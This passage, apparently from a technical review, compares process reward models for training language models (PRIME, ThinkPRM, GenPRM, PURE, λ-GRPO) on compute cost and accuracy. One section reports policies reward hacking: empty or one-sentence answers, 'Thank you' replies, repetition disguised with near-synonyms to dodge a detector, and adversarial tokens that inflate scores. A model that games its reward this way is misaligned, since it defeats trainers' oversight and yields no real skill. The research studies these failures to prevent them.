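| Training the scorer | none | one training run, repeated with new labels if the policy outgrows it | an update in every iteration | short fine-tuning of a reasoning model, or updates during training |
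| Scoring a rollout | comparing answers or running tests | one pass through one model | one pass through each of two models | writing a critique, which may be longer than the solution |

### Labels and data

Monte Carlo labelling takes a lot of compute because every step needs its own completions. For a ten-step solution with eight completions per step, Yuan and colleagues count 80 extra rollouts. Most are shorter than a full solution because they start partway through. If the steps are equally long, the 80 rollouts together contain about as much text as 36 full solutions.

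The abstract of Yuan's paper claims that the implicit PRM outperformed Math-Shepherd with less than 1/38 of the training data, but both models learned from the same problems and solutions. According to the body of the paper, the ratio is for computation. Math-Shepherd used 38.8 times as much for data collection and training as the implicit PRM trained with cross-entropy.

Even as a ratio of computation, 38.8 is higher than the ten-step example suggests. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per model parameter, and training on one takes about 6. For each token of a solution, an implicit PRM needs about 10 operations per parameter, with 2 for sampling, 6 for training and 2 for the reference model. A classifier of the same size needs 8 for sampling and training, plus 72 for the 80 completions, or 160 if they are all full length. It therefore needs 8 to 17 times as much computation as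 the implicit PRM. The ratio may be higher in Yuan's experiment because the solutions had more steps or because a larger model completed them.

PRIME does not need a separate dataset for its PRM either. Cui and colleagues tried starting the PRM from EurusPRM, which they had trained on 500,000 additional examples, but training went better when they started it from a copy of the fine-tuned policy. They suspect that EurusPRM's training data differed too much from the policy's own rollouts.

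Generative PRMs need fewer training examples than classifiers, but each example can take much more work to produce. Zhao and colleagues discarded about half of their data to get GenPRM's 23,000 examples, so they must have labelled about 47,000 solutions. At ten steps per solution and 64 completions per step, that would take 30 million completions. Math-Shepherd's 440,000 solutions would have required 35 million at ten steps per solution and eight completions per step. Zhao's total was probably somewhat lower, since no completions are needed for steps after one with a success rate of zero. Still, GenPRM seems to have used about as many completions as Math-Shepherd for far fewer solutions. QwQ-32B also had to critique every step, including those in the discarded half.

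ThinkPRM was much cheaper to build. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their largest verifier, which has 32 billion parameters, in 4.5 hours on a single A100 GPU. However, they selected its 1,000 training critiques using human labels that OpenAI had already paid for. In a new subject, someone would first have to produce about 8,100 step labels. That would take more than 2,000 hours at the rate mathematicians graded Hard2Verify's olympiad proofs, though easier material would take less time. ThinkPRM also needs a starting model that can already reason at length, and the label count doesn't include the cost of training that model.

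### What PRIME adds to each training step

Cui and colleagues timed PRIME on eight A800 GPUs against RLOO, the same algorithm with only outcome rewards. The table gives seconds per training step.

| Part of the step | Outcome reward alone | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rollouts | 282.4 | 281.7 |
| Updating the policy | 157.9 | 156.6 |
| Updating the PRM | 0 | 150.9 |
| Everything else | 90.4 | 91.1 |
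| Total | 530.7 | 680.3 |

By these figures, PRIME takes 28% longer per step, although the paper's text gives the increase as 24%. The PRM update accounts for nearly all the extra time. It takes about as long as the policy update because both models have 7 billion parameters and train on the same answers. The table does not list the scoring passes separately, so they may be part of the 150.9 seconds. PRIME needs no extra GPU memory because the training software moves the other models to main memory during the PRM update.

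PRIME's longer steps reduce its advantage but do not eliminate it. PRIME reached the outcome-reward run's training reward in 40% of the steps, which works out at about half the time. But training with outcome rewards alone could complete about 308 steps in the time PRIME takes for 240, so comparisons at equal step counts favour PRIME.

Using the current policy as the reference model somewhat reduces the computation PRIME needs. The policy update already requires the policy's probabilities for each token, so this saves a pass through a separate model.

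The relative overhead falls when solutions are long, because generating them takes up more of each training step. Cui and colleagues estimate it at about 18% for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They also claim that PRIME was 25% faster than DeepScaleR on that model, based on 446.7 GPU-hours for PRIME and roughly 600 for DeepScaleR's first stage. But PRIME ran for only a third as many steps, so it used about 2.3 times as many GPU-hours per step. The comparison is a poor measure of PRIME's overhead because the two runs used different GPUs and may have used different software.

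Monte Carlo estimates during training are far more expensive. In Cui's comparison, 96 steps took 13.94 hours with VinePPO and 1.22 hours with PRIME.

An implicit PRM that only ranks finished solutions needs no updates, but running its reference model still takes extra compute. In Yuan's timings, generating and scoring solutions from Mistral-7B took 1.5 times as long with an implicit PRM as with an ordinary reward model. The ratio was 1.4 for Llama-8B and 1.1 for Llama-70B, because a larger solver takes up more of the total time. Removing the reference model would eliminate the difference, and doing so hardly changed accuracy in Yuan's tests.

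### What written critiques would add

ThinkPRM's critiques are mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. PRIME's main experiment samples four answers to each of 256 problems, or 1,024 rollouts per iteration. Using ThinkPRM to critique each rollout once would take 1.0 to 5.1 million tokens. The policy generates perhaps 1.4 million, if its answers are as long as the ones in its fine-tuning data, which averaged 1,390 tokens.

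If the verifier generated critiques as fast as PRIME generates rollouts, the critiques would take roughly 200 to 1,000 seconds per iteration. That would add 38% to 190% to the time of an iteration that uses only outcome rewards, compared with 28% for PRIME. This estimate is for a frozen 7-billion-parameter verifier that critiques every rollout once. A 14-billion-parameter verifier would need about twice the computation, and one that learns during training, like TANGO's, would also need computation for its own updates.

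If the training algorithm uses the critique's written verdict on each step, one critique per rollout is enough. But ThinkPRM's numerical score covers all the steps so far, so scoring a ten-step solution after every step would take ten critiques, though the early ones would probably be shorter.

CAPO needs more computation because a judge with 70 or 72 billion parameters critiques each solution four times. If each critique were as long as the solution, a 72-billion-parameter judge would need about 41 times as much computation for the four critiques as a 7-billion-parameter policy uses to write the solution. A much smaller judge may be enough for some methods, as it was for TP-GRPO.

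### More solutions or more critiques?

The computation spent on critiques could instead pay for more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these options for answering questions with a trained model. They used the same model as solver and verifier, and measured the cost of $S$ solutions with $V$ critiques each as

$$C(S,V) = S\,(1 + \lambda V),$$

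where $\lambda$ is the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. In their main experiment $\lambda$ was 2, so a solution with 32 critiques cost as much as 65 solutions without any. Earlier studies had compared methods at equal numbers of solutions, which leaves out this cost. By that measure, the verifier looked four times as efficient as majority voting.

On small budgets, majority voting did better than the verifier at equal computation. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 MATH problems, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME, it needed 4 times as much to match majority voting and 16 times as much for a 2.5% improvement. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the right answer can be too rare to win a vote. On those problems,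 it improved on majority voting by up to 30% in relative terms.

Singhi and colleagues also measured how best to divide a growing compute budget $C$ between generating solutions and critiquing them. The optimal number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the optimal number of critiques per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the best split has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

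A classifier can be a compromise that adds little computation. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, sampled 32 solutions to each 2025 AIME problem from a 32-billion-parameter model. Scoring the solutions with a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier added 2% to the computation used for sampling, while critiquing each one once with a 32-billion-parameter verifier took over 50% more computation than the sampling. The critiques took about 76 times as much computation as the classifier's scores, but the verifier was also about 21 times as large. The classifier also saved computation by reading only the final write-up of each solution, without the long reasoning before it.

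Majority voting solved 66.6% of the problems, while picking the solution the classifier scored highest solved only 60.8%. Combining the scores with the vote raised accuracy to 69.1%. Critiques beat this combination only when the budget was larger than what it takes to sample roughly 35 solutions.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that, for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two methods in which a model critiques and revises its own work did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a verifier guides the choice among several candidates for each step. When the number of solutions times the number of candidates per step was fixed at 36, six to nine solutions with four to six candidates per step usually worked best. That total does not include the compute used for the verifier's scores.

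*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests a verifier that can decline to approve an answer. The verifier generated an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, about as many as eight solutions at 5,284 tokens each. If input tokens also count, it used as many as 19 solutions. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers it approved were right (88%). Accepting an answer only when eight sampled solutions all agreed gave 29 right answers out of 35 (83%). The difference is equivalent to fewer than two answers in 35.

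None of these experiments trained a policy. Extra rollouts are more useful in training than extra votes are at test time, because an outcome verifier can check the rollouts against known answers. By the estimate for ThinkPRM, the computation for one critique per rollout could instead raise PRIME's group size from 4 to between 7 and 18, not counting the computation for updates on the extra rollouts. But a critique can identify which step failed, which a single outcome score cannot do.

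### Which costs disappeared and which moved

On problems with an outcome verifier, implicit PRMs don't need step labels, and PRIME doesn't need separately prepared data either. The main remaining work is training a second model alongside the policy.

Generative PRMs shift much of the work from labelling to the models that write the critiques, and that work grows with every rollout they judge. PRIME's 592 training steps produce about 606,000 rollouts. Writing one critique for each would take as much computation as Monte Carlo labelling of 12,000 to 61,000 ten-step solutions, assuming equal model sizes and solution lengths. A classifier trained on those labels could score each rollout in later runs in a single pass, so it would take less computation overall if people can reuse it often enough. But if the policy improves beyond what the classifier can judge reliably, new Monte Carlo labels would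 take 10 to 50 times as much computation per rollout as a critique.

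## Can the model being trained exploit them?

A PRM is worth using only as long as high scores go with good solutions, and training can quickly break that link. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2024 AIME problems, with a frozen discriminative PRM as the only source of reward. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the classifier that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

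The test was harsh, because a model this small can solve almost no AIME problems and had hardly any honest way to raise its reward. Still, reward hacking of this kind can come from three different sources, and the newer designs address different ones:

- The scorer can be wrong and give a bad step a high score. Generative PRMs try to prevent this by reasoning before they give a verdict.
- The policy can drift away from the text on which the scorer was accurate. PRIME responds by updating its implicit PRM in every round.
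- The rule that combines the step scores can reward the wrong behaviour even if every score is right. PURE, a method that Cheng, Qiao and colleagues introduced in *Stop Summation* (2025), changes this rule.

The one-sentence answer is mainly a failure of the rule for combining step scores. The PRM correctly scored the sentence as error-free, but the reward for a solution was its lowest step score, which can stay high even if the answer contains no mathematics.

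### Mistakes in the scorer

Tiwari and colleagues also looked for scoring mistakes without training a policy. They altered existing solutions or questions and measured how much the scores changed for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, the Qwen classifier and a Skywork model that estimates the chance of success. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change.

| Alteration | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
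|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs ignored harmless rewording, as they should. But an unrelated question cost a solution much less than a question with changed numbers, so both often gave credit for correct work on the wrong problem. (The paper's text describes the Skywork model as reliably catching unrelated questions, with a typical drop of 0.8, which is hard to square with an average of 0.20.)

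A policy trained against a smaller Skywork PRM exploited such weaknesses. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rephrasing its solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, lowered their average reward from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. Given the low accuracy, the rest of the gain did not necessarily come from better reasoning.

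In another test, the researchers searched for short sequences of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The sequences they found raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions that the search had not used. The search failed against the Qwen PRM, even though a policy trained with reinforcement learning had learned to exploit that model within 100 steps. The search had to raise the score of a solution that still contained its error, whereas the policy could leave out the solution altogether. A PRM's resistance to this kind of search is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy can exploit it in training.

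Training a scorer on different labels can change which mistakes it makes without making it safe from exploitation. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a policy trained against a PRM with human step labels ended up writing empty or nonsensical responses. The researchers then trained a new classifier on the same dataset, using labels from their unsupervised PRM instead. Those responses disappeared, but the policy still hacked the reward by writing its whole solution as one long step.

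### Adding up the scores

In standard reinforcement learning, a step's value is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that adding rewards up this way is the main cause of hacking with PRMs. In the shopper's problem, for example, suppose a PRM scores each step from −1 to 1 and gives 0.9 to any line without a mistake, even one that only restates the question.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
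|---|---|---|---|
| Right, four steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Wrong addition in step 3 | 0.9, 0.9, −0.8, −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| The same, after four restatements of the question | 0.9 (six times), −0.8, −0.2 | 4.4 | −0.8 |
| One restatement and nothing else | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The padded wrong solution scores higher than the right one under the sum. Padding doesn't raise the minimum, because the worst step still determines it. But the last row shows that a single empty line scores as well as a correct solution under the minimum.

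PURE turns the minimum into step-level credit. If $w$ is the worst of $K$ steps, step $t$ gets the return

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_K) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i.$$

With $T = 0.1$, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. Jia and colleagues later used the same kind of weighting to train their weakest-link PRM.

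Cheng's example from a real training run is a nine-step answer about rotating a complex number. The PRM scored the first three steps, which only plan the solution, between 0.75 and 0.99, and gave several later steps negative scores, down to −0.70. Summing the scores gives the first planning step an advantage of +2.54 and most of the solution steps negative advantages, so the policy would learn to plan and not to solve. The weighted version gives every step a small penalty, with the largest on the first step that has a negative score. The paper presents the low-scoring steps as errors, but the printed calculation looks correct, including its answer of 6 − 5i. If so, the PRM also made mistakes in this example, and taking the minimum only limited their effect.

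The minimum divides credit rather coarsely. In the shopper's wrong solution, steps 1 to 3 all get −0.8 and step 4 gets 0, so the two valid multiplications get the same penalty as the faulty addition. Cheng and colleagues accept this on the grounds that earlier steps led to the worst one.

The formula can also give a weaker step a larger return when scores are positive, though the paper does not discuss this. Suppose the first step scores 0.5. A second step that scores 0.9 gets a return of 0 because it comes after the worst step, while one that scores 0.4 becomes the worst step and gets a return of 0.4. Clear errors don't cause this problem because their scores are negative, and subtracting 1 from every score would remove it.

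### What stopped the collapses

Cheng and colleagues trained a discriminative PRM on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. Some runs also used outcome rewards on a random tenth of the problems. The first four runs in the table started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the last from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Rule | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | PRM alone | collapsed at step 25 |
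| Sum | PRM, plus outcome rewards on 10% of problems | collapsed at step 25 |
| Minimum | PRM alone | reward hacking at step 270 |
| Minimum | PRM, plus outcome rewards on 10% of problems | stable |
| Minimum | the same, with the PRM's rewards doubled | collapsed at step 365 |

Using the minimum instead of the sum fixed the early collapse, but outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems did not. By step 80, both runs with the sum averaged around 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* gives a similar explanation, that adding up imperfect scores also adds up their errors.

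With the minimum and the PRM alone, the policy eventually learned to write nothing, or only an irrelevant pleasantry such as "Thank you." The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening line gets a high score even if it is the whole response. Cheng and colleagues saw this hacking in every run that relied only on the PRM, and consider it inevitable with discriminative PRMs.

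Outcome rewards fixed this second failure, since an empty response never contains the right answer. They worked even though only about 800 problems had known answers, probably because the policy can't predict from a problem's text whether a verifier will check the answer.

The collapse at step 365 showed that the verifier did not penalize repetition. Some responses had become long and highly repetitive but still passed the answer check, so training reinforced the repetition and accuracy fell sharply within five updates. The researchers tried withholding the outcome reward when a repetition detector flagged a response, but the policy switched to near-synonyms, which the detector missed.

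The policy can also exploit the baseline. In PURE's experiments, subtracting the average step reward of the other responses from each step led the policy to avoid line breaks and write everything as one step. PURE switched to a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps. PRIME's per-token baseline has a similar bias, but it affects the number of tokens instead of steps.

Even with a better baseline, taking the minimum probably favours short solutions when scores are noisy, because each extra step is another chance of a wrongly low score.

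Across the three starting models, the PRM alone averaged 45.1% on the benchmarks, outcome rewards alone 44.2%, and the mixture 48.1%. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they exclude any damage from later hacking. The mixture's largest lead over outcome rewards was 53.3% to 48.3%, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 4.5 of those 5 points came from solving nine more of the 40 problems in an AMC competition set.

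### Keeping up with the policy

A better combination rule cannot help if the scores become unreliable as the policy changes. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a clear case, using a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts. The process reward on validation tasks kept rising during training, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the policy may have drifted too far from the PRM's training data, and that this data may have included too few rollouts.

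Cui and colleagues designed PRIME to prevent this kind of over-optimisation, and they compared three versions of its PRM:

- a copy of the fine-tuned policy, updated in every round (PRIME's default);
- EurusPRM, trained beforehand and also updated in every round;
- EurusPRM, frozen.

Each PRM's accuracy was measured by how often it gave the right answer a higher reward than the wrong one, in pairs of answers from the policy. During training, the frozen PRM's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while both updated PRMs became more accurate. The policy's results followed the same pattern. It did best with the default PRM and worst with the frozen one.

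Drift is the more likely cause of the frozen PRM's decline, though part of it could have come from the pairs becoming harder to judge. As a policy improves, its wrong answers may look more like right ones, but the updated PRMs improved despite this. The frozen PRM hindered training but apparently didn't cause a collapse, since the paper reports none like those in Cheng's experiments. PRIME also gives an outcome reward on every problem, which probably helped prevent one.

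The comparison has no frozen version of the default PRM. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned policy would be useless because all its rewards would stay at zero. Freezing the default PRM after 100 rounds and continuing to train the policy would test more cleanly what later PRM updates contribute.

EurusPRM also never caught up, even with updates. If updates corrected a PRM's errors quickly, the starting model should have mattered little after 200 rounds. Cui and colleagues suspect a mismatch in training data. If they are right, their updates remove it only slowly.

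### Does updating solve the problem?

Cui and colleagues claim that online updates work by "fundamentally mitigating reward hacking". The updates can correct exploits that produce wrong answers, without new step labels. Suppose the PRM overrates a stock phrase, and the policy starts to use it everywhere. If answers with the phrase succeed less often than their scores predict, the next PRM update lowers the rewards of their tokens, including those of the phrase.

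But an update corrects only errors that show up in the outcome labels. When a solution contains a wrong step and still reaches the right answer, training raises the reward of every token in it, including those in the wrong step. Padding that often appears with right answers can also gain reward, whether or not it helped.

The labels must also be reliable. Cui and colleagues treat exact matching against a known answer as unhackable, which is reasonable if only the answer's correctness matters. But the repetitive responses in Cheng's experiment also had correct answers. An implicit PRM trained on them would learn to reward repetition, so updating it could speed up the collapse.

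PRIME also keeps the sum of the PRM's token rewards over the whole answer, although how the PRM divides that sum among the steps mostly cancels out, as shown earlier. If the PRM gives each token in a passage 10% more probability than the reference model does, each token adds $0.05 \times \log 1.1 \approx 0.005$ to the reward, so about 210 such tokens would add as much as a right answer. PRIME's baseline removes much of this incentive once the other answers all contain similar text, but a policy could still gain reward from such text before then.

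The experiments are too small to show whether these weaknesses matter in practice. The longest PRIME run trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 800 rounds, or 3,200 gradient steps, and accuracy grew steadily throughout. This is encouraging because PURE's failures appeared after 270 and 365 steps. But Cui and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model for fewer than 100 steps, and a larger model may find exploits that a smaller one does not. The evidence supports the claim that updating reduces hacking on problems with known answers, but not the stronger claim that it does so "fundamentally".

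### Is a judge that writes harder to fool?

Written critiques should catch the crudest exploits. A model that has to explain why "Thank you" is a valid step in a geometry problem would probably reject it. Cheng and colleagues suggest generative PRMs as a possible remedy for both empty and repetitive answers, but did not test any.

How easily the policy can exploit a judge depends largely on what the judge reads and what it has to decide. GenPRM judges each step from the steps written so far, so its score for a promising first line can't reflect that nothing follows. CAPO's judge reads the whole solution, but it only identifies wrong steps, and a promise to solve the problem is not wrong. When the policy can't solve a problem, it is penalized for an honest attempt with one mistake but not for an empty answer.

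This is again a problem with the combination rule. Even a perfect judge would not fix it, because the easy steps that CAPO's policy wrote under the highest penalty were correct.

TP-GRPO merges neighbouring steps that get the same verdict, so four restatements of the question earn a single reward. He et al. chose this design partly to stop a policy from collecting rewards by repeating steps that get good verdicts. Merging also reduces the effect of individual misjudgements, which is useful because the step verdicts are, as He et al. acknowledge, unstable.

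*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that superficial responses can win favourable verdicts from a range of language models used as judges. Retraining the judges produced models called Master-RMs, which resisted these responses. The 32-billion-parameter version judged 95.2% and 86.8% of answers correctly on two public benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. But these judges check answers against known ones, which is easier than finding a flawed step. Resisting a known set of tricks is also easier than resisting a policy that keeps searching for new ones.

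High accuracy before training gives limited protection against such a search. Suppose a judge rejects 95% of flawed solutions and accepts the other 5%, which share a style of argument whose flaws it doesn't detect. Training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. If each round multiplies the odds of that style among flawed solutions by 1.5, the style makes up three quarters of them after ten rounds. The same judge would then miss most errors.

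Generative verifiers can therefore suffer from drift as much as classifiers do, and a frozen one cannot recover. TANGO keeps training its verifier, and DeepSeekMath-V2 adds a second model to check the critiques, but both still depend on the signals used to train those models. Tiwari and colleagues recommend training PRMs on adversarial examples, combining PRMs with different weaknesses, adding outcome verification, and running reinforcement learning against a PRM as a stress test before relying on it. Combining PRMs seems promising in their case because one of their PRMs rewarded empty answers and the other rewarded elaborate but wrong ones. They did not test the combination.

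No published study appears to have trained the same policy against an implicit and a generative PRM and measured reward hacking in each case. Tiwari and colleagues tested only discriminative PRMs. The comparison between TANGO and PRIME used the same base model and data, but it measured accuracy, and both methods included an outcome reward that could hide weaknesses in the step scores. A fair test of exploitability would let each PRM supply the entire reward. The outcome verifier would only measure the policy's accuracy and provide labels for updating the implicit PRM. The test would compare how many steps each policy trains before its accuracy stops rising while its reward continues to rise.

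## Is a separate step reward needed when outcome rewards work?

Implicit PRMs and written critiques both add a second model to training, which takes computation and gives the policy something to exploit. The extra model is hard to justify if outcome rewards already assign enough credit to steps. Part of the case that they do is a mathematical argument about GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used.

### The process reward inside GRPO

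Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training with a certain kind of PRM. Their proof looks at rollouts that begin with the same text. A token in the shared text has the same log-probability gradient in every rollout that contains it, and the update adds up these identical gradients, each multiplied by its own rollout's advantage. If $\lambda$ is the set of rollouts that share the text, the sum is

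$$\sum_{i \in \lambda} A_i \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = |\lambda| \cdot \frac{\text{mean}_{\lambda}(r) - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $\text{mean}_{\lambda}(r)$ is the average reward of the rollouts in $\lambda$. That average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the chance of success from the shared text, with the rollouts themselves as the completions. GRPO therefore acts as if it cut each rollout at the points where it separates from the others and scored every piece.

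The shopper's problem shows the effect, using the four solutions from the discussion of written critiques. Two are correct throughout, one adds 12 and 30 to get 32 but later corrects the mistake, and one makes the same mistake and gets the wrong answer. Assume that solutions use the same wording wherever they share a step.

| Text | Rollouts containing it | Right answers among them | Net advantage |
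|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 + 30 = 42, then 50 − 42 = 8 | 2 | 2 | +0.58 |
| 12 + 30 = 32 | 2 | 1 | −0.58 |
| "Wait, 12 + 30 is 42", then 8 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 50 − 32 = 18 | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |

In the repaired solution alone, outcome rewards reinforce the wrong addition by +0.58. But the failed solution penalizes the same text three times as strongly, so the net effect on it is a penalty. GRPO therefore discourages the mistake and encourages the repair without a separate judge. The largest penalty still falls on the valid subtraction in the last row because this hidden PRM, like Monte Carlo labels, estimates success rather than validity.

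The equivalence is exact if every token in the group counts equally and each batch is used for only one update, so that clipping has no effect. The original GRPO doesn't meet the first condition because it divides each rollout's contribution by its length. In practice, the more important condition is that rollouts share text token for token. A paraphrase counts as different text, and after a rollout's last overlap with another, all its tokens get the plain outcome reward.

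Sullivan and Koller checked how often rollouts overlap while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. With six rollouts per problem, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings, and with 36 rollouts, all 1,100 groups had at least one. Two rollouts count as overlapping even if they share only their first word, so the share of tokens inside shared text is more informative. That share rose steeply as validation accuracy levelled off, so the hidden step credit was richest when the policy had stopped varying much of what it wrote. Sampling at a temperature of 0.75, which favours likely tokens, also made overlaps more common.

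The theorem makes precise how comparing rollouts assigns credit to steps, but it only regroups the terms of a sum, so it doesn't reveal any learning signal that GRPO wasn't already using. The success-rate estimates are also crude. If two of six rollouts share a passage, the passage's estimated success rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, whereas GenPRM used at least 32 completions per step.

Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the factor $|\lambda|$, which gives more weight to passages that more rollouts share. In one of their examples, three of six rollouts share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The opening averages 0.33 against a group mean of 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely, even though it led to the best answer. It's debatable whether this is a flaw, because the opening did worse on average, and a policy gradient should weight text by how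 often the policy writes it. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it.

On five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 51.8% to 55.8%, while plain GRPO lowered it to 48.4%. With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, λ-GRPO scored 57.4% and GRPO 53.9%, but 3.0 points of that 3.5-point gap come from five more problems solved on two small competition sets. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, λ-GRPO scored 1.6 points higher than GRPO in one setting and 0.2 lower in the other. These results are too uneven to establish that λ-GRPO is better, but it is easy to try because the extra calculation took only about ten seconds per training run.

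### Judging steps without step labels

Outcome training also seems to produce models that can judge steps. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted two reasoning models to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B 83.7, compared with 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best trained classifier they tested.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Both reasoning models wrote an analysis before their verdict, which the classifier can't do. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only imitated DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 76.7, so much of the ability can also come from imitation.

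In a more direct test, Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on outcome rewards alone and tested it on ProcessBench during training. Its F1 rose together with its problem-solving accuracy, but on grade-school and MATH problems most of the F1 gain came in the first 80 steps, while accuracy lagged behind. They interpret this as the model learning to recognise valid reasoning before it can produce it. Another possibility is that, like ThinkPRM, the model improved largely by learning to finish its check and give a usable verdict.

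Models also judge solutions more accurately on problems they can solve. QwQ-32B judged 83% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself and 72% when it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, which had no such reinforcement learning, the figures were 73% and 31%. Some problems are harder both to solve and to check, so the correlation doesn't show that one skill produces the other.

If a strong policy can judge steps itself, an external PRM may add little. Feng and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter classifier to choose among 64 answers from each reasoning model, and the classifier tied with majority voting on all three competitions. When each model ranked its own answers, it beat majority voting by one or two problems in three of the six comparisons and tied in the other three.

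Self-judging was weakest on hard problems. On one problem from a Chinese competition, three of QwQ-32B's 64 answers were right. The model accepted 55 of the 64, including two of the right ones. DeepSeek-R1 got 19 of 64 right and accepted 39, including ten of the right ones. Both models would have done slightly better by accepting answers at random, although Feng and colleagues take DeepSeek-R1's result as a sign that stronger models judge themselves more reliably.

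These findings are a reason not to train a PRM from step labels when a reasoning model is available. They are weaker evidence about step rewards in training, because none of the experiments used the verdicts as a reward.

### Comparisons by other teams

In three comparisons by other teams, PRIME beat outcome rewards alone by 1.1 points (SPRO's experiments), 7.8 points (TANGO's) and 4.1 points (iStar's, on WebShop). These results carry extra weight because the inventors of a method have reason to tune it more carefully than its baseline. However, none of the three teams gave the outcome-reward runs the extra time that PRIME needs.

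A fourth team used PRIME as a baseline in tasks where a model converses with a user, such as mathematics tutoring. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that PRIME converged in these tasks only when its implicit rewards were combined with the outcome advantage. The two had equal weight.

The most favourable result for generative PRMs comes from a team testing its own model. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained on rewards from a PRM that writes its reasoning averaged 41.1% on MATH-500 and two years of AIME, compared with 38% for training on known answers. Random rewards left the policy at its starting level of 29.7%, so the gain from training was real. The advantage over known answers is less certain, because solving three more AIME problems would be enough to produce it. It is also unclear from accuracy alone whether the computation spent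 on critiques would have helped more as extra rollouts.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) did match computation in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, though for a different kind of step reward. They ran 1,668 training runs on six models of up to 4 billion parameters and fixed the main hypotheses and comparisons in advance. To compute the step reward, they cut each rollout into six segments, sampled several completions from each of the five cuts, and credited each segment with the change in the estimated success rate. With four completions per cut, the completions made up 91% of all generated tokens. On the same token budget, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 584 updates with outcome rewards and only 50 with the step reward.

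After equal numbers of updates, the step reward was 1.5 points ahead. The table shows how many percentage points each method finished ahead of or behind outcome rewards with equal budgets. The learned critic predicts success from the policy's internal state and needs no completions.

| Step signal | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, four completions per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
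| Monte Carlo, two completions per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Monte Carlo, one completion per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, credit for changes in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned critic, used as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The time comparison stops when the faster run has used up its tokens, so the Monte Carlo runs get few updates. In a separate study with longer solutions, every method trained for as long as the outcome-reward run. The version with four completions finished 3.3 points behind. The version with one completion finished 1.1 points behind, which could be noise, and an adaptation of VinePPO also trailed by 1.1 points.

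Monte Carlo completions take the most compute of any way to get step credit, so their large deficits don't carry over to PRIME. The critic is a closer match because it added 23% to 24% to training time, while PRIME's PRM adds 28%. But the critic was a much simpler model than PRIME's PRM, so its small losses at equal training time don't show how a full-sized PRM would do.

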